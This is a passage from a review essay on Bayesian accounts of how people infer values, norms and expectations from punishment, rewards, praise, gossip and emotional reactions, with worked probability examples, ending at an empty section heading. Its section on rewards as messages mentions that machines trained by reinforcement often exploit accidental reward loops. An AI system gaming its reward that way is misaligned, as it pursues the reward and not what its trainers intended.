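The second observer in the calculation distrusts an authority for punishing a harmless act. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) tested this with more familiar situations. In the first experiment, 528 Americans read that the police had fined a man $1,000 and given him 100 hours of community service for a protest in a park. Depending on the version, he was protesting against either government corruption or laws that ban animal cruelty. Participants rated the police as less legitimate when they punished the protest against corruption (3.15 versus 4.50 on a seven-point scale), and were less willing to comply with them (4.78 versus 5.49).

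Participants might have expected the police in the corruption story to enforce more unjust laws later, so in the second experiment Alam and Rai asked 414 people about a new rule on park closing hours that was the same in both versions. People were still somewhat less willing to comply if the police had punished the protest against corruption (5.48 versus 5.93).

The remaining experiments also varied the reputation of the police, who were either widely respected for fairness and transparency or often criticised for corruption and bias. The fourth experiment recruited people with criminal records. The fifth replaced the protest with John handing out fliers without a permit. The fliers either discouraged littering or argued that people should be free to litter. The table shows how many points each factor added or took away.

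| Experiment | Effect of an agreeable cause on legitimacy | Effect of a good reputation on legitimacy | Effect of an agreeable cause on willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (608 people) | −1.10 | +0.62 | −0.54 |
| Fourth (272 people) | −1.19 | +0.80 | −0.93 |
| Fifth (517 people) | −1.14 | +0.72 | −0.52 |

The reputation of the police had no reliable effect on willingness to comply in any of the three experiments. Alam and Rai argue that the fifth experiment counts against Bayesian models of punishment. According to these models, what observers know about the authority should matter more when their beliefs about the act are weaker. Littering is a much less serious moral issue than corruption, yet participants' agreement with John mattered more than the reputation of the police.

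But people can be certain about minor matters. Most people presumably have no doubt that asking others not to litter is harmless, and the model's predictions depend on how sure observers are, not on how strongly they feel. Testing the prediction would require an act that observers are unsure about, such as daxing. Another problem, which Alam and Rai acknowledge, is that their descriptions of the cause still changed views of the act more than their descriptions of the police changed views of the police. The general result fits the model well, since people thought worse of an authority who severely punished something they considered right. The compliance results go beyond the model, which only covers beliefs.

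### Punishments that do no harm

In the utility equation, a punishment's severity is the harm it does to the agent. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, argue that people interpret punishment as a message, whose meaning can differ sharply from its value as an incentive. In their four experiments, people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred them. They also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected agents to learn more when the message was easier to work out.

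These findings are about what people expect, and agents may learn less from a harmless punishment than people think. But they reveal a gap in the 2025 model. A punishment that doesn't harm the agent has a U_agent of zero, the same as doing nothing. If it is also no burden to the authority, the model predicts that observers will learn the same from both. But a teacher who makes a pupil stand up and explain why lying is wrong has clearly not ignored the lie. A fuller model would need a separate term for what the punisher wants others to understand, much like the one in models of teaching with rewards. Radkani and colleagues suggest comparing punishment with reprimands in future work.

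### A scolding in the cafeteria

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) opens with a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees one person carry a tray to the far end of the room and another leave a tray on the table. A third person then loudly scolds the second. The visitor has to work out whether there is a norm about trays or these people just have different preferences. Tan and Ong propose that observers treat a desire as belonging to one person and a norm as a constraint on everyone there, so the visitor can combine evidence from several people to infer the norm.

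Suppose the visitor initially thinks the norm has a 0.5 probability of existing. People leave their trays with probability 0.3 if there is a norm and 0.7 if there isn't, so seeing one person leave a tray lowers the probability of a norm to 0.30. Suppose a bystander scolds with probability 0.3 if there is a norm and 0.05 if there isn't. A scolding then raises the probability of a norm to 0.72. If nobody had said anything, it would have fallen only to 0.24, because most people keep quiet even when there is a norm. If the bystander is quick to scold, and would do so with probability 0.25 even without a norm, the scolding raises the probability only to 0.34.

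The scolding also changes what the visitor should infer about the person who left the tray. Suppose people who dislike returning trays leave them with probability 0.9 when there is no norm and 0.5 when there is. For people who don't mind returning trays, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. If the visitor starts with even odds that the person dislikes returning trays, seeing them leave one should raise that probability to 0.64 if there is no norm and 0.83 if there is. Someone who breaks a norm has probably acted on a stronger preference, though a newcomer may not have known about the norm.

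Tan and Ong tested three versions of this idea with 200 Americans. In the full version, norms affect both what people want and what they do. In the second, norms affect only what people do. In the third, norms affect actions only by changing what people want. Participants considered a diner who left a tray and a pedestrian who dropped some paper. In each case, a bystander could ask the person to clean up or say nothing.

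As the models predict, participants thought a norm less likely after someone broke it, and more likely again if the bystander objected. Averaged over the two stories, the full version had the highest correlation with people's judgments, but only slightly (0.94, against 0.93 and 0.91). In the tray story, it did worst of the three and no better than a model with desires alone. Participants' direct answers are better evidence for the full version. They said that a norm would change what people wanted, and would change how people acted even if their desires stayed the same.

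Many participants were already sure that the norms existed, so an objection could do little to raise their confidence. Using invented acts would have reduced this problem. Each approach could also be improved by drawing on the other. Radkani and colleagues model the punisher's motives in much more detail, while Tan and Ong include the conduct of people who comply. Such conduct can be good evidence of a norm before anyone gets scolded, as when a traveller sees nearly everyone return their trays.

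### Punishers who expect to be watched

So far, the punisher has not cared what observers would conclude. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, drop this assumption. A punisher in their model first works out what an observer would infer from each response, then adds the value of a good reputation to the utility:

U(response) = direct utility + r × P(desired impression | response)

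The weight r is how much the punisher cares about the audience's opinion. To find the probability of the desired impression, the punisher imagines an observer who uses inverse planning and assumes that the punisher is not trying to impress anyone.

Suppose punishing someone does 1 unit of good for society, and may also cost the punisher something or bring a payment. The punisher puts a weight of 1 on their own payoff and wants to seem unselfish, with r = 5. The audience thinks that the punisher is equally likely to be unselfish, with a weight of 0.2 on their own payoff, or selfish, with a weight of 2. With τ = 1, the punisher acts with these probabilities:

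| Payoff for punishing | If reputation doesn't matter | If the punisher wants to seem unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| +1 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| +4 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A cost makes punishing more attractive because a selfish person would avoid that cost. A small payment makes the punisher look greedy, but a large enough payment outweighs the damage to their reputation.

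Radkani and colleagues compare this pattern with results from three earlier papers. In experiments with small sums of money, people were more willing to pay to punish a selfish stranger when a future partner was watching. They were less willing if they'd already had a chance to show generosity by helping someone, especially when a future partner was watching. In one of Rai's studies, people were less likely to punish if they would receive a small payment for it. In another, people imagined they could punish a co-worker for insider trading. They were less willing to do so for a small reward than for no reward, but a very large reward made them willing again.

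The match is encouraging but not a strict test, because the researchers chose the model's settings by hand for each experiment. They also found no experiment that varied only the cost of punishing, so they could not directly test the prediction that a higher cost can make people more willing to punish.

Authorities may also want to persuade observers that an act is wrong, which can conflict with wanting to look fair. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends the 2022 model to authorities facing a polarized audience. It distinguishes an authority who wants to change the audience's moral beliefs from one who wants the audience's approval. The results so far are simulations, meant to generate predictions for later experiments.

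Observers should be more careful about inferring a punisher's motives if the punisher cares about reputation. In the illustration, an audience that sees someone pay 1 unit to punish, and doesn't suspect a concern for reputation, assigns a probability of 0.72 that the person is unselfish. But if both selfish and unselfish people want to seem unselfish, with r = 5, selfish people will also pay to punish with probability 0.75, and the audience should assign a probability of only 0.56 that the punisher is unselfish. The audience would also have to estimate how much the punisher values its opinion. A punishment is better evidence of what the punisher values if it happens in private or before people whose opinion the punisher doesn't care about.

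## Rewards, praise and gossip: allowing for the evaluator's aims and standards

People have aims besides looking good when they praise or punish. Parents praise toddlers to teach them, and friends may praise each other's work to be kind. An observer who knows the evaluator's aim and how freely they give praise or blame can allow for both.

### Rewards as messages

When a two-year-old uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him candy, he could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be what his parents want. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, investigated which conclusion teachers expect a learner to draw. Teachers who use rewards as reinforcement expect the learner to seek as much reward as possible, while those who use rewards as communication expect the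 learner to work out which behavior the rewards are meant to indicate.

A single act can't distinguish the two kinds of learner, since both will repeat whatever earned the candy. Ho and colleagues therefore used a task with several steps. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right corner. It should go up the left side and along the top, keeping out of the garden that fills the other four tiles.

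A trainer might give the dog 1 unit of reward for every correct move and take away 1 for every wrong one. Going straight home takes four correct moves and earns 4 units. The dog could also walk a loop: up, up and right, then down through the garden and back to the start. Two of those six moves are wrong and four are correct, including the step out of the garden, so the loop earns 2 units. If the day lasts ten steps, a dog that walks the loop once and then goes home earns 6. With no time limit, a dog that only wants rewards can keep repeating the loop and never needs to go home. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

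A dog that treats rewards as messages has no reason to walk the loop. In the communicative model, the learner considers every possible policy, meaning a full list of which move to make on each tile, and asks which one the teacher has in mind:

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | moves made, policy) × P(policy)

There are 2,592 possible policies on this grid. On the first tile, the dog can only go up or right. If the teacher rewards a correct move with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, one biscuit for going up raises the probability that up is correct from 0.5 to 0.9. A second raises it to 0.99. A dog that wants to know the route therefore learns little from the second biscuit, although a greedy dog values it as much as the first.

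In the first experiment, 39 adults gave feedback on single moves by 24 different dogs, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. They also said which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile. Thirty-six of them created at least one loop of moves from which a dog could gain net reward, even by their own account of what dogs like. The feedback for the six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average.

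Trainers didn't all mean the same thing by a reward. One group of 15 mostly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. When a trainer in the second group rewards a backward step, the treat means only that the dog is allowed to be there. An observer who assumes that every treat marks progress would misunderstand what this trainer wants.

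People might have intended their rewards as incentives and failed to notice the loopholes. Ho and colleagues tested this in three further experiments, in which 540 people trained learners that responded to feedback. Some learners inferred the trainer's wishes and others maximized reward. The first kind learned the whole route from their trainers. The reward-maximizers learned to stay on the path, but often walked back and forth collecting rewards instead of going home. Their trainers saw this over ten simulated days and still didn't cut the rewards for intermediate steps any more than the other trainers did. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom. In simulations, a teacher who gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path, and punished mistakes along the way, could teach every kind of learner.

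The trainers' persistence is good evidence that they meant their rewards as messages, though it doesn't rule out poor incentive design. Ho and colleagues mention that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create these loops by accident when they train machines. Ten short days may not be long enough for a beginner to find the fault. The experiments also used simulated learners, so they can't show how real children or dogs interpret rewards.

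Teaching also changes how much praise an agent gets. In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog that followed the correct route for seven consecutive days, and their rewards for the intermediate steps shrank over that time. A trainer who uses rewards to inform has less to teach once the dog knows the route. An observer who sees a beginner get more praise than an expert could easily mistake the beginner for the better performer.

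### Learning from someone else's verdicts

People can also learn what an evaluator values from the evaluator's judgments of other people's conduct. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with the ultimatum game in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences*. A Proposer offers a way to split some money, and a Receiver either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. People often reject offers that give them much less than half, but rarely reject offers that give them more than half.

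In the first experiment, 200 adults began by responding to offers as Receivers. They then made decisions for another Receiver, called the Teacher, without gaining or losing money themselves. After each decision, they saw whether the Teacher would have preferred to accept or reject the offer. On three of every five trials, they also rated how fair the offer was and saw the Teacher's rating. The Teacher never praised, blamed or paid the participants, who only observed the Teacher's verdicts on the Proposers. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again.

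One Teacher objected only to getting less than half, and the other also objected to getting more than half. Rejection rates rose more among participants who learned from the second Teacher than among those who learned from the first, by 10 percentage points for offers of 70% and 15 points for offers of 90%.

Zhang and colleagues tested two main explanations of how participants learned what the Teacher wanted. In simple reinforcement learning, a person keeps a separate score for accepting and rejecting each kind of offer, and raises the score of whichever response matched the Teacher's. In the preference model, the person estimates the Teacher's dislike of being behind and of being ahead, much like the weights b and h in the dictator game. For an offer that puts the Teacher ahead, the standard form of this utility is:

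U(accept) = Teacher's share − β × amount ahead

Rejecting is worth 0 because nobody gets anything. Suppose the Teacher rejects an offer of 70 when the Proposer would keep 30. Then 70 − 40β must be below 0, so β must be above 1.75. An offer of 90 would then have a utility below 90 − 80 × 1.75 = −50, so the Teacher should reject that too. A person using the preference model can work this out without seeing the Teacher respond to an offer of 90, but simple reinforcement learning would give them no reason to change their mind about that offer.

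The second experiment tested this by withholding the Teacher's responses to the most unequal offers. Participants who had seen the Teacher reject 70% offers still became more willing to reject 90% offers, by 12 points more than the other group. In both experiments, the preference model also fitted people's choices better than the alternatives, including a reinforcement model that lets learning spread to similar offers. The preference model isn't strictly Bayesian, since it keeps one best guess for each weight and moves that guess towards the limit that each verdict implies.

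Some of this advantage probably does not come from learning. In the first experiment, a model in which people have fixed views about unequal splits and never learn also beat the three simplest reinforcement models. The generalization to unseen offers is therefore stronger evidence than the overall fit.

It is less certain that participants adopted the second Teacher's values. Neither experiment had a group with a neutral Teacher, so part of the difference could come from the first Teacher making people more comfortable taking the larger share. The editors of eLife, which published the paper, rate the evidence as incomplete for this reason. Zhang and colleagues reply that an indifferent teacher caused little change in a similar earlier experiment, but they agree that stricter controls are needed.

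### Praise from someone who praises everything

A verdict is informative only if the evaluator might have given a different one. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) tested whether preschoolers understand this. Forty children aged four and five each traced two shapes, and the experimenter put the tracings in envelopes. The children then watched videos of two teachers looking at a boy's six tracings, three good and three bad. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six, while the other said it only about the good ones and called the bad ones okay.

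The experimenter took the envelopes away, then brought them back and said that each teacher had called one of the child's tracings great. When asked which tracing was their best, 72.5% of the children chose the one the selective teacher had praised. In a version about another student's work, 87.2% of 86 adults did the same.

A third experiment tested whether children just think that rare praise is worth more. In it, 23 four-year-olds saw the selective teacher alongside one who praised only the bad tracings, so both gave the same amount of praise. Of these children, 73.9% chose the tracing praised by the teacher whose praise matched the quality of the work.

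Bayes' rule shows how much the teacher's standards matter. In the table, the observer starts with even odds that a piece of work is good.

| Teacher | Praises good work | Praises bad work | Probability the work is good after praise | Probability the work is good after no praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Generous | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Contrary | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

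The generous teacher's praise is very weak evidence that the work is good. Even if ten such teachers independently praised the same work, the probability that it was good would rise to only 0.76. The generous teacher's silence is more informative than her praise, because she is rarely silent.

Observers must estimate these rates from experience, but a few examples can be enough. Suppose an observer initially considers every rate of praise equally likely. After seeing the selective teacher judge six tracings, the observer should expect her to praise 80% of good work and 20% of bad work. When she next praises a piece of work, the probability that it is good is therefore 0.80. The observer should expect the teacher who praised all six to praise 80% of good work and 80% of bad work, so her praise leaves the probability at 0.50.

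The children's choices fit this reasoning, but they don't show that children estimate the rates. An observer who estimated them should prefer the selective teacher more strongly when the alternative is the contrary teacher, whose praise is a bad sign. The children chose the selective teacher about equally often in both experiments, though samples this small could miss a moderate difference. The children also came from preschools where adults may give unusual amounts of support. They could easily see which of Johnny's tracings were good, but someone who can't judge the work has no direct way to check the teacher's standards.

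People can also infer something about a teacher's aims from indiscriminate praise. When Asaba and colleagues asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93% of adults chose the one who had praised everything. Children were about evenly split, perhaps because honest feedback can also seem nice.

Standards may also vary from one pupil to the next. Ho and colleagues describe research on the "praise/criticism paradox", in which people took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good sign when the teacher already knew their ability. Suppose a teacher praises a correct answer to an easy question with probability 0.8 if she thinks the pupil is weak and 0.2 if she thinks the pupil is able. A classmate who started at even odds should conclude from the praise that there is a 0.8 probability that she thinks the pupil is weak. The communicative model misses this because feedback in the model depends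 only on whether an act was correct. Ho and colleagues suggest adding the teacher's belief about the learner's competence.

### Gossip and what children see for themselves

Gossip gives children evaluations of people they may later meet. *From Gossip to Evidence* (2026) reports two experiments with 192 children aged four to six, who heard gossip about someone and then saw that person behave in a way that contradicted it. Five- and six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to change their evaluation, and children changed theirs more often after negative gossip than after positive. When children knew that the gossiper had a personal motive, they relied more on what they had seen. Knowing about the motive mattered more than the child's age or whether the gossip was positive.

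Bayesian reasoning could produce both of the last two results if children expect most people to be kind. Suppose, for example, that a child gives a stranger a 0.8 probability of being kind, and that honest gossip is correct with probability 0.8. A kind person acts kindly with probability 0.8 and an unkind one with probability 0.3. A gossiper with a grudge would speak badly of an unkind person with probability 0.8 and of a kind person with probability 0.6.

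| What the child hears | Probability of being kind after the gossip | Probability after seeing the opposite behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Positive gossip | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Negative gossip | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Negative gossip from someone with a grudge | 0.75 | 0.89 |

When a child has heard positive gossip about someone, one unkind act doesn't outweigh it, because the gossip agreed with what the child already expected. After negative gossip, one kind act is enough to restore the child's good opinion, especially if a grudge could explain the gossip.

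Some evidence supports this optimism. Tang, Zhang and Harris (2023), in *Does first‐hand evidence undermine young children's initial trust in positive gossip?*, gave seventy Chinese five- and six-year-olds conflicting gossip about an absent person. The children tended to believe the positive version at first. In the 2026 experiments, moral judgments of the person were also harder to change than predictions of what the person would do. This seems reasonable, since one act is limited evidence about someone's character.

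Other results suggest that children take negative gossip more seriously than positive gossip. Scimex's *I heard a rumour...that kids are more likely to believe gossip coming from multiple sources* describes an experiment in which 108 seven-year-olds heard puppets gossip and then decided how to share stickers. Positive gossip affected their decisions only if it came from several puppets, but negative gossip affected them even if it came from one. The paper itself, *Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip*, suggests that this is a sensible precaution, because a child who believes false praise may trust someone harmful, while one who believes false criticism only misses a possible friend. If this is right, the children's decisions reflect how harmful a mistake would be as well as what they believe, so a child who avoids someone after one bad report may not be convinced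 that the report is true.

*Study: Gossip Trumps Truth* (Bryner) reports an experiment in which adults were influenced by gossip about other players even though they knew exactly how those players had behaved. If the gossip describes the same behavior, this counts the evidence twice. The gossip influenced participants even when its source was described as a "nasty miser". The researchers suggest that people may not connect stinginess with dishonesty, which would be sensible because a miser can still tell the truth. By contrast, *Trust tangles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a trust game with 108 children aged five and six, children adjusted their trust to the gossiper's reputation and relationships.

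### What a disagreement reveals

Two evaluators may disagree because what they saw or heard was unclear, not only because one of them is wrong. In *Children use disagreement to infer what happened*, Amemiya, Heyman and Gerstenberg (2024) studied whether children aged 7 to 11 recognize this. In one story, Sam says something to Robin, who then paints Sam's wagon. Two people who overheard Sam either agree that Sam wanted this or disagree about it. The children have to infer whether Sam said "Please paint my wagon" or "My wagon would look better in a new color".

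In the researchers' example, two listeners agree about a clear request with probability 0.8 and about an ambiguous remark with probability 0.5. If both kinds of statement are equally likely beforehand, a disagreement gives

P(ambiguous | disagree) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71

If the listeners agree, the probability is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38. Agreement is weaker evidence because two people can easily interpret an ambiguous remark the same way.

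In the first experiment, a disagreement made the 52 children more likely to infer that someone had made an ambiguous remark, but only the ten- and eleven-year-olds drew this inference reliably. The second experiment, with 110 children, removed an irrelevant third option and showed each child both versions of every story. This time even seven-year-olds drew the inference, though older children still drew it more strongly.

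Half of the children in the second experiment did the reverse task, predicting whether listeners would agree. They expected agreement 77% of the time after a clear request and disagreement 57% of the time after an ambiguous remark. These predictions were about equally good at every age, so younger children seem to have the forward model but use it less consistently. Amemiya and colleagues describe this with a softmax rule in which choices become less random with age. If a child believes the remark was ambiguous with probability 0.71, the child chooses that answer 61% of the time with β = 1 and 78% of the time with β = 3.

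Applying Bayes' rule directly to the children's predictions gave results that correlated with their inferences at 0.96, and allowing randomness to fall with age raised the correlation to 0.98. Both correlations are based on only ten averages, one for each combination of five ages and two outcomes, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. The fit also can't explain why older children choose more consistently, though better working memory is one possibility.

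These stories are about what Sam wanted, but the same reasoning could apply to whether Robin deserves blame. If one person blames Robin and another defends him, an observer should consider that Sam's wishes were unclear and that Robin may have meant well. This inference depends on both evaluators judging honestly.

### What children infer about a punished person's family

Children may also draw conclusions about people nobody has judged. Gerdin, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Inferences about Punishment*, asked 458 American children aged five to eight and 220 adults about people whose mothers had been in prison. Children were more likely than adults to say that people grow up to go to prison because their biological mother was incarcerated. Five- and six-year-olds were more likely than older children and adults to predict that someone born to an incarcerated mother would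 have contact with the legal system.

This could reflect essentialism, the belief that people have a fixed inner nature, which they might inherit from their parents. But an observer could make the same prediction for other reasons, such as expecting poverty to affect both mother and child. Evidence from the third study was mixed. Essentialism changed with age on a questionnaire, but not on a task that made participants choose between essentialist and other explanations. Gerdin and colleagues suggest that the youngest children may consider both biological and social causes important.

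A mother's criminal sentence is at best weak evidence about her child's values. To draw that inference, an observer has to assume that the mother acted on bad values and that she passed them on, and the sentence doesn't establish either.

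## Emotional reactions as judgments of what someone did

People often show a judgment without saying anything. A colleague may wince at a joke, or look astonished when a friend turns up on time. An observer can use these reactions to infer what people want and expect, because emotions depend on both.

Psychologists call the evaluation behind an emotion an appraisal. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes two ways observers reason about other people's appraisals. In one, third-person appraisal, the observer reasons forward from an event to an emotion. If Bob hears that Sally got a glowing performance review and knows she wants a promotion, he will expect her to be pleased. If he also knows she didn't anticipate the review, he will expect her to be surprised too.

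Reverse appraisal runs backward. Someone who sees Sally look happy and surprised as she opens a gift can infer that she wanted it and wasn't expecting it. When the person didn't cause the outcome, Bayes' rule gives:

P(beliefs, desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | outcome, beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

Both kinds of reasoning rely on the observer's own theory of emotions, which may be wrong about what people really feel.

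### Split or steal

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a detailed model of the forward direction. It uses a British television game in which two players, here called Arthur and Bella, secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The players can make promises to each other before they choose.

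The emotions that follow are partly judgments. A player who feels contempt is judging the opponent, and one who feels guilt is judging himself. Observers who know only the two choices and the size of the jackpot expect Arthur to feel joy, relief and gratitude if both players split, but disappointment, envy and contempt if he splits and Bella steals.

The model has three modules. The first infers Arthur's motives from his choice by inverse planning. It starts with a utility much like the one for the dictator game:

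U(choice) = m × money − h × amount ahead − b × amount behind

The model averages this over what Arthur thinks Bella will do. (It also puts the amounts on a logarithmic scale and compares the money with what Arthur had hoped to win.) But the game has a studio audience, so the full version adds three weights for reputation:

U(choice in public) = U(choice) − r₁ × E[m | choice] × jackpot + r₂ × E[h | choice] × jackpot + r₃ × E[b | choice] × jackpot

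E[m | choice] is how much an audience would think Arthur cares about money after seeing his choice, and the other two expectations work the same way. Arthur may want to look less greedy, more reluctant to take an unfair share, or less willing to let others exploit him. Before he acts, he works out what observers would infer, as the punisher who expects an audience does.

A separate group of observers judged players' motives from a single choice, and the model's inferences were very similar. Observers thought that a player who split, compared with one who stole, cared less about money, minded being ahead more, minded being behind less, and cared more about not looking greedy. They thought a player who stole cared more about looking like a strong competitor.

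### From motives to emotions

The second module computes appraisals by comparing what Arthur got with what he expected, with what he would have got if Bella had chosen differently, and with what he would have got if he had chosen differently himself. It makes these comparisons for money, inequality and reputation, which gives 19 appraisals.

Suppose the jackpot is worth 10 units, and Arthur splits because he thinks Bella will split with probability 0.8. He expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 units, but Bella steals and he gets nothing, so his prediction error for money is −4. He would have had 5 units if Bella had split. If he had stolen too, he would still have no money, but he wouldn't be 10 units behind someone who had tricked him. Disappointment depends on the first two comparisons, while embarrassment depends more on the last.

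The third module turns appraisals into ratings of 20 emotions. Houlihan and colleagues estimated the weight of each appraisal in each emotion from people's predictions, rather than defining the emotions in advance. They used a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. In the fitted model, gratitude rises with the money won, and rises further if the opponent could have taken it all but didn't. Envy depends heavily on how much the player minds being behind.

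To estimate these weights, the researchers showed 554 people a video about the game and then eight outcomes each, with jackpots from $2 to $207,365. They tested the model on another 1,512 people, who also got a short description of each player. The 20 players included a software engineer at Google and a city council member about to run for the state senate.

The table compares the full model with two reduced ones. The first treats choices as random, so they carry no information about motives, and the second assumes that players care only about money. The scores are concordance coefficients, which resemble correlations but are lower when predictions are consistently too high or too low.

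| Model | Agreement with people's emotion predictions | Agreement about how a described player differs from an undescribed one |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| No inference from the choice | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money only | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The money-only model does badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, as expected, but also on joy. For a given jackpot, people predicted about as much joy for a player who split and took half as for one who stole and took all. The model that learns nothing from choices can't explain surprise. Observers infer from a split that the player trusts the opponent, so they predict the most surprise when a player splits and the opponent steals.

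The first column shows results from a fairly lenient test. The players were new, but the four outcomes were the same as before, so a model could do well by learning the usual emotions for each outcome. The money-only model also has only two appraisals, while the full model has 19.

The second column is a stricter test, because the model has to predict how emotions will differ between people in the same situation. For example, observers thought the engineer minded being exploited more than the council member did, and predicted that he would feel more envy if he split and his opponent stole. The full model made the same prediction. Its score of 0.44 is modest, but observers disagreed about many of the players, so no model could have come close to 1. The researchers also gave the model people's ratings of each player's motives, so it didn't have to infer them from job descriptions.

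This model predicts emotions from values. The observers saw what both players did and predicted how one of them would feel, but they didn't have to infer a player's values from an emotion. Houlihan and colleagues also didn't check what real players felt.

The model could in principle be used in reverse, to infer what happened from someone's emotions. Suppose an observer hears only that Arthur felt very guilty, and thinks strong guilt has a probability of 0.6 if he stole from someone who split and 0.1 after each of the other three outcomes. If all four outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he stole from someone who split rises from 0.25 to 0.67. The guilt is also evidence that he dislikes taking more than his share, so it can improve the observer's opinion of his values while making the observer more confident that he did something wrong.

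### From a face back to a wish

*Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested reverse appraisal. In its first story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction and rated the four combinations of belief and desire.

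Participants could tell what Grace wanted, but usually not what she had believed. They identified the right combination of desire and belief in only two of eight cases. Another group, who also saw her face before she knew John's fate, identified it in all eight.

Bayes' rule explains why Grace's expression before she learns John's fate is better evidence of what she believed than her expression afterward. If she smiles on learning that John is alive, she presumably wanted him to live, but she would smile whichever plane she thought he was on. Suppose that before the news she would have looked distressed with probability 0.9 if she thought he was on the crashed plane and 0.1 if she thought he was safe. Seeing her distress then raises the probability that she thought he was on the crashed plane from 0.5 to 0.9.

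Participants should have been able to infer Grace's belief from her surprise even without the earlier photograph, but they hardly used it. They could see the surprise, since another group recognised it in the same faces without knowing the story. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may have read it as a sign of stronger happiness or distress. People also thought Grace would look just as surprised by John's death whether or not she had expected it, perhaps because a death is always a shock.

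In a second story, Grace puts white powder in John's coffee, believing it to be either sugar or poison. Her act is now evidence too, so the full calculation is:

P(belief, desire | act, outcome, reactions) ∝ P(final reaction | belief, desire, act, outcome) × P(earlier reaction | belief, desire, act) × P(act | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

When Grace's belief and desire explained what she did, participants correctly inferred both from her final expression alone. But in one case she wanted John to live, thought the powder was poison, and looked happy and surprised when he survived. Participants concluded that she had thought it was sugar, even though John's survival would then not have surprised her. They relied more on the assumption that people act sensibly than on her expression. Doing so usually helps observers, but it will mislead them when someone acts under threat or compulsion.

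The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 or higher with people's inferences in all the main experiments. Without Grace's expressions, the correlations were between 0.09 and 0.53. Without her act, they fell from 0.985 to 0.84 when participants saw only her final reaction, and from 0.95 to 0.89 when they saw both reactions, though the second drop wasn't statistically reliable. The researchers took every probability in the model from other participants' ratings, so, as with the praise for fetching coffee, the close fit shows that people's forward and backward judgments agree, but it doesn't explain why they expect particular expressions.

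Children also seem to find desires easier to infer than beliefs. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017), children of about five could tell what a character wanted when her expression stayed equally positive or negative throughout, but they didn't consistently work out what she believed.

### Surprise at someone's success

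Surprise is more useful for learning what someone expected of another person. In *You're surprised at her success?* (Asaba, Wu and colleagues, 2020), two students get the same result, but only one of them surprises their teacher. The study asked 67 adults which student was better. When both students had succeeded, 92% of answers named the one who hadn't surprised the teacher, and when both had failed, 93% named the one who had surprised the teacher.

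For an illustration, suppose an able student succeeds with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3. The teacher's expectations are right 80% of the time. She looks surprised with probability 0.7 when a result contradicts them and 0.1 when it doesn't. An observer who starts with even odds should then give these probabilities that the student is able:

| Result | Result alone | Teacher surprised | Teacher not surprised |
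|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Failure | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The teacher's surprise cancels nearly all the credit the student would otherwise get for succeeding. But if the teacher's expectations were no better than chance, the observer would learn nothing about the student from her surprise, and the probabilities would stay at 0.75 and 0.13.

The 2020 paper tested only 28 children, so the researchers ran larger, preregistered experiments for *When Success Is Surprising* (Asaba, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Children aged six to eight made the same inference as adults, though less reliably, and four- and five-year-olds did not. In a control experiment where the teacher was surprised by something irrelevant, such as a hat, only 13 of 90 children answered all four questions in the predicted way, compared with 41 of 90 when she reacted to the students. About six would have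 done so by guessing, so a few children may have relied on a simple association or assumed that the surprise had something to do with the student.

Much younger children can learn simpler things from another person's surprise. Infants aged 12 to 18 months usually look longer at an improbable event than at a probable one. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2024), this difference shrank or reversed after the infants saw someone else look surprised, as if they now expected something unusual.

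Strictly speaking, a surprised face shows only what the evaluator believed. Asaba and colleagues chose a teacher as the evaluator because teachers usually know their students, but they warn that surprise at a girl's success in math could pass on a stereotype. The same reasoning should apply to values. If Maria's friends look amazed that she helped someone move house, a newcomer can infer that they thought her unhelpful, and may come to think so too, despite having just heard that she helped.

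### Smiling over broken cups

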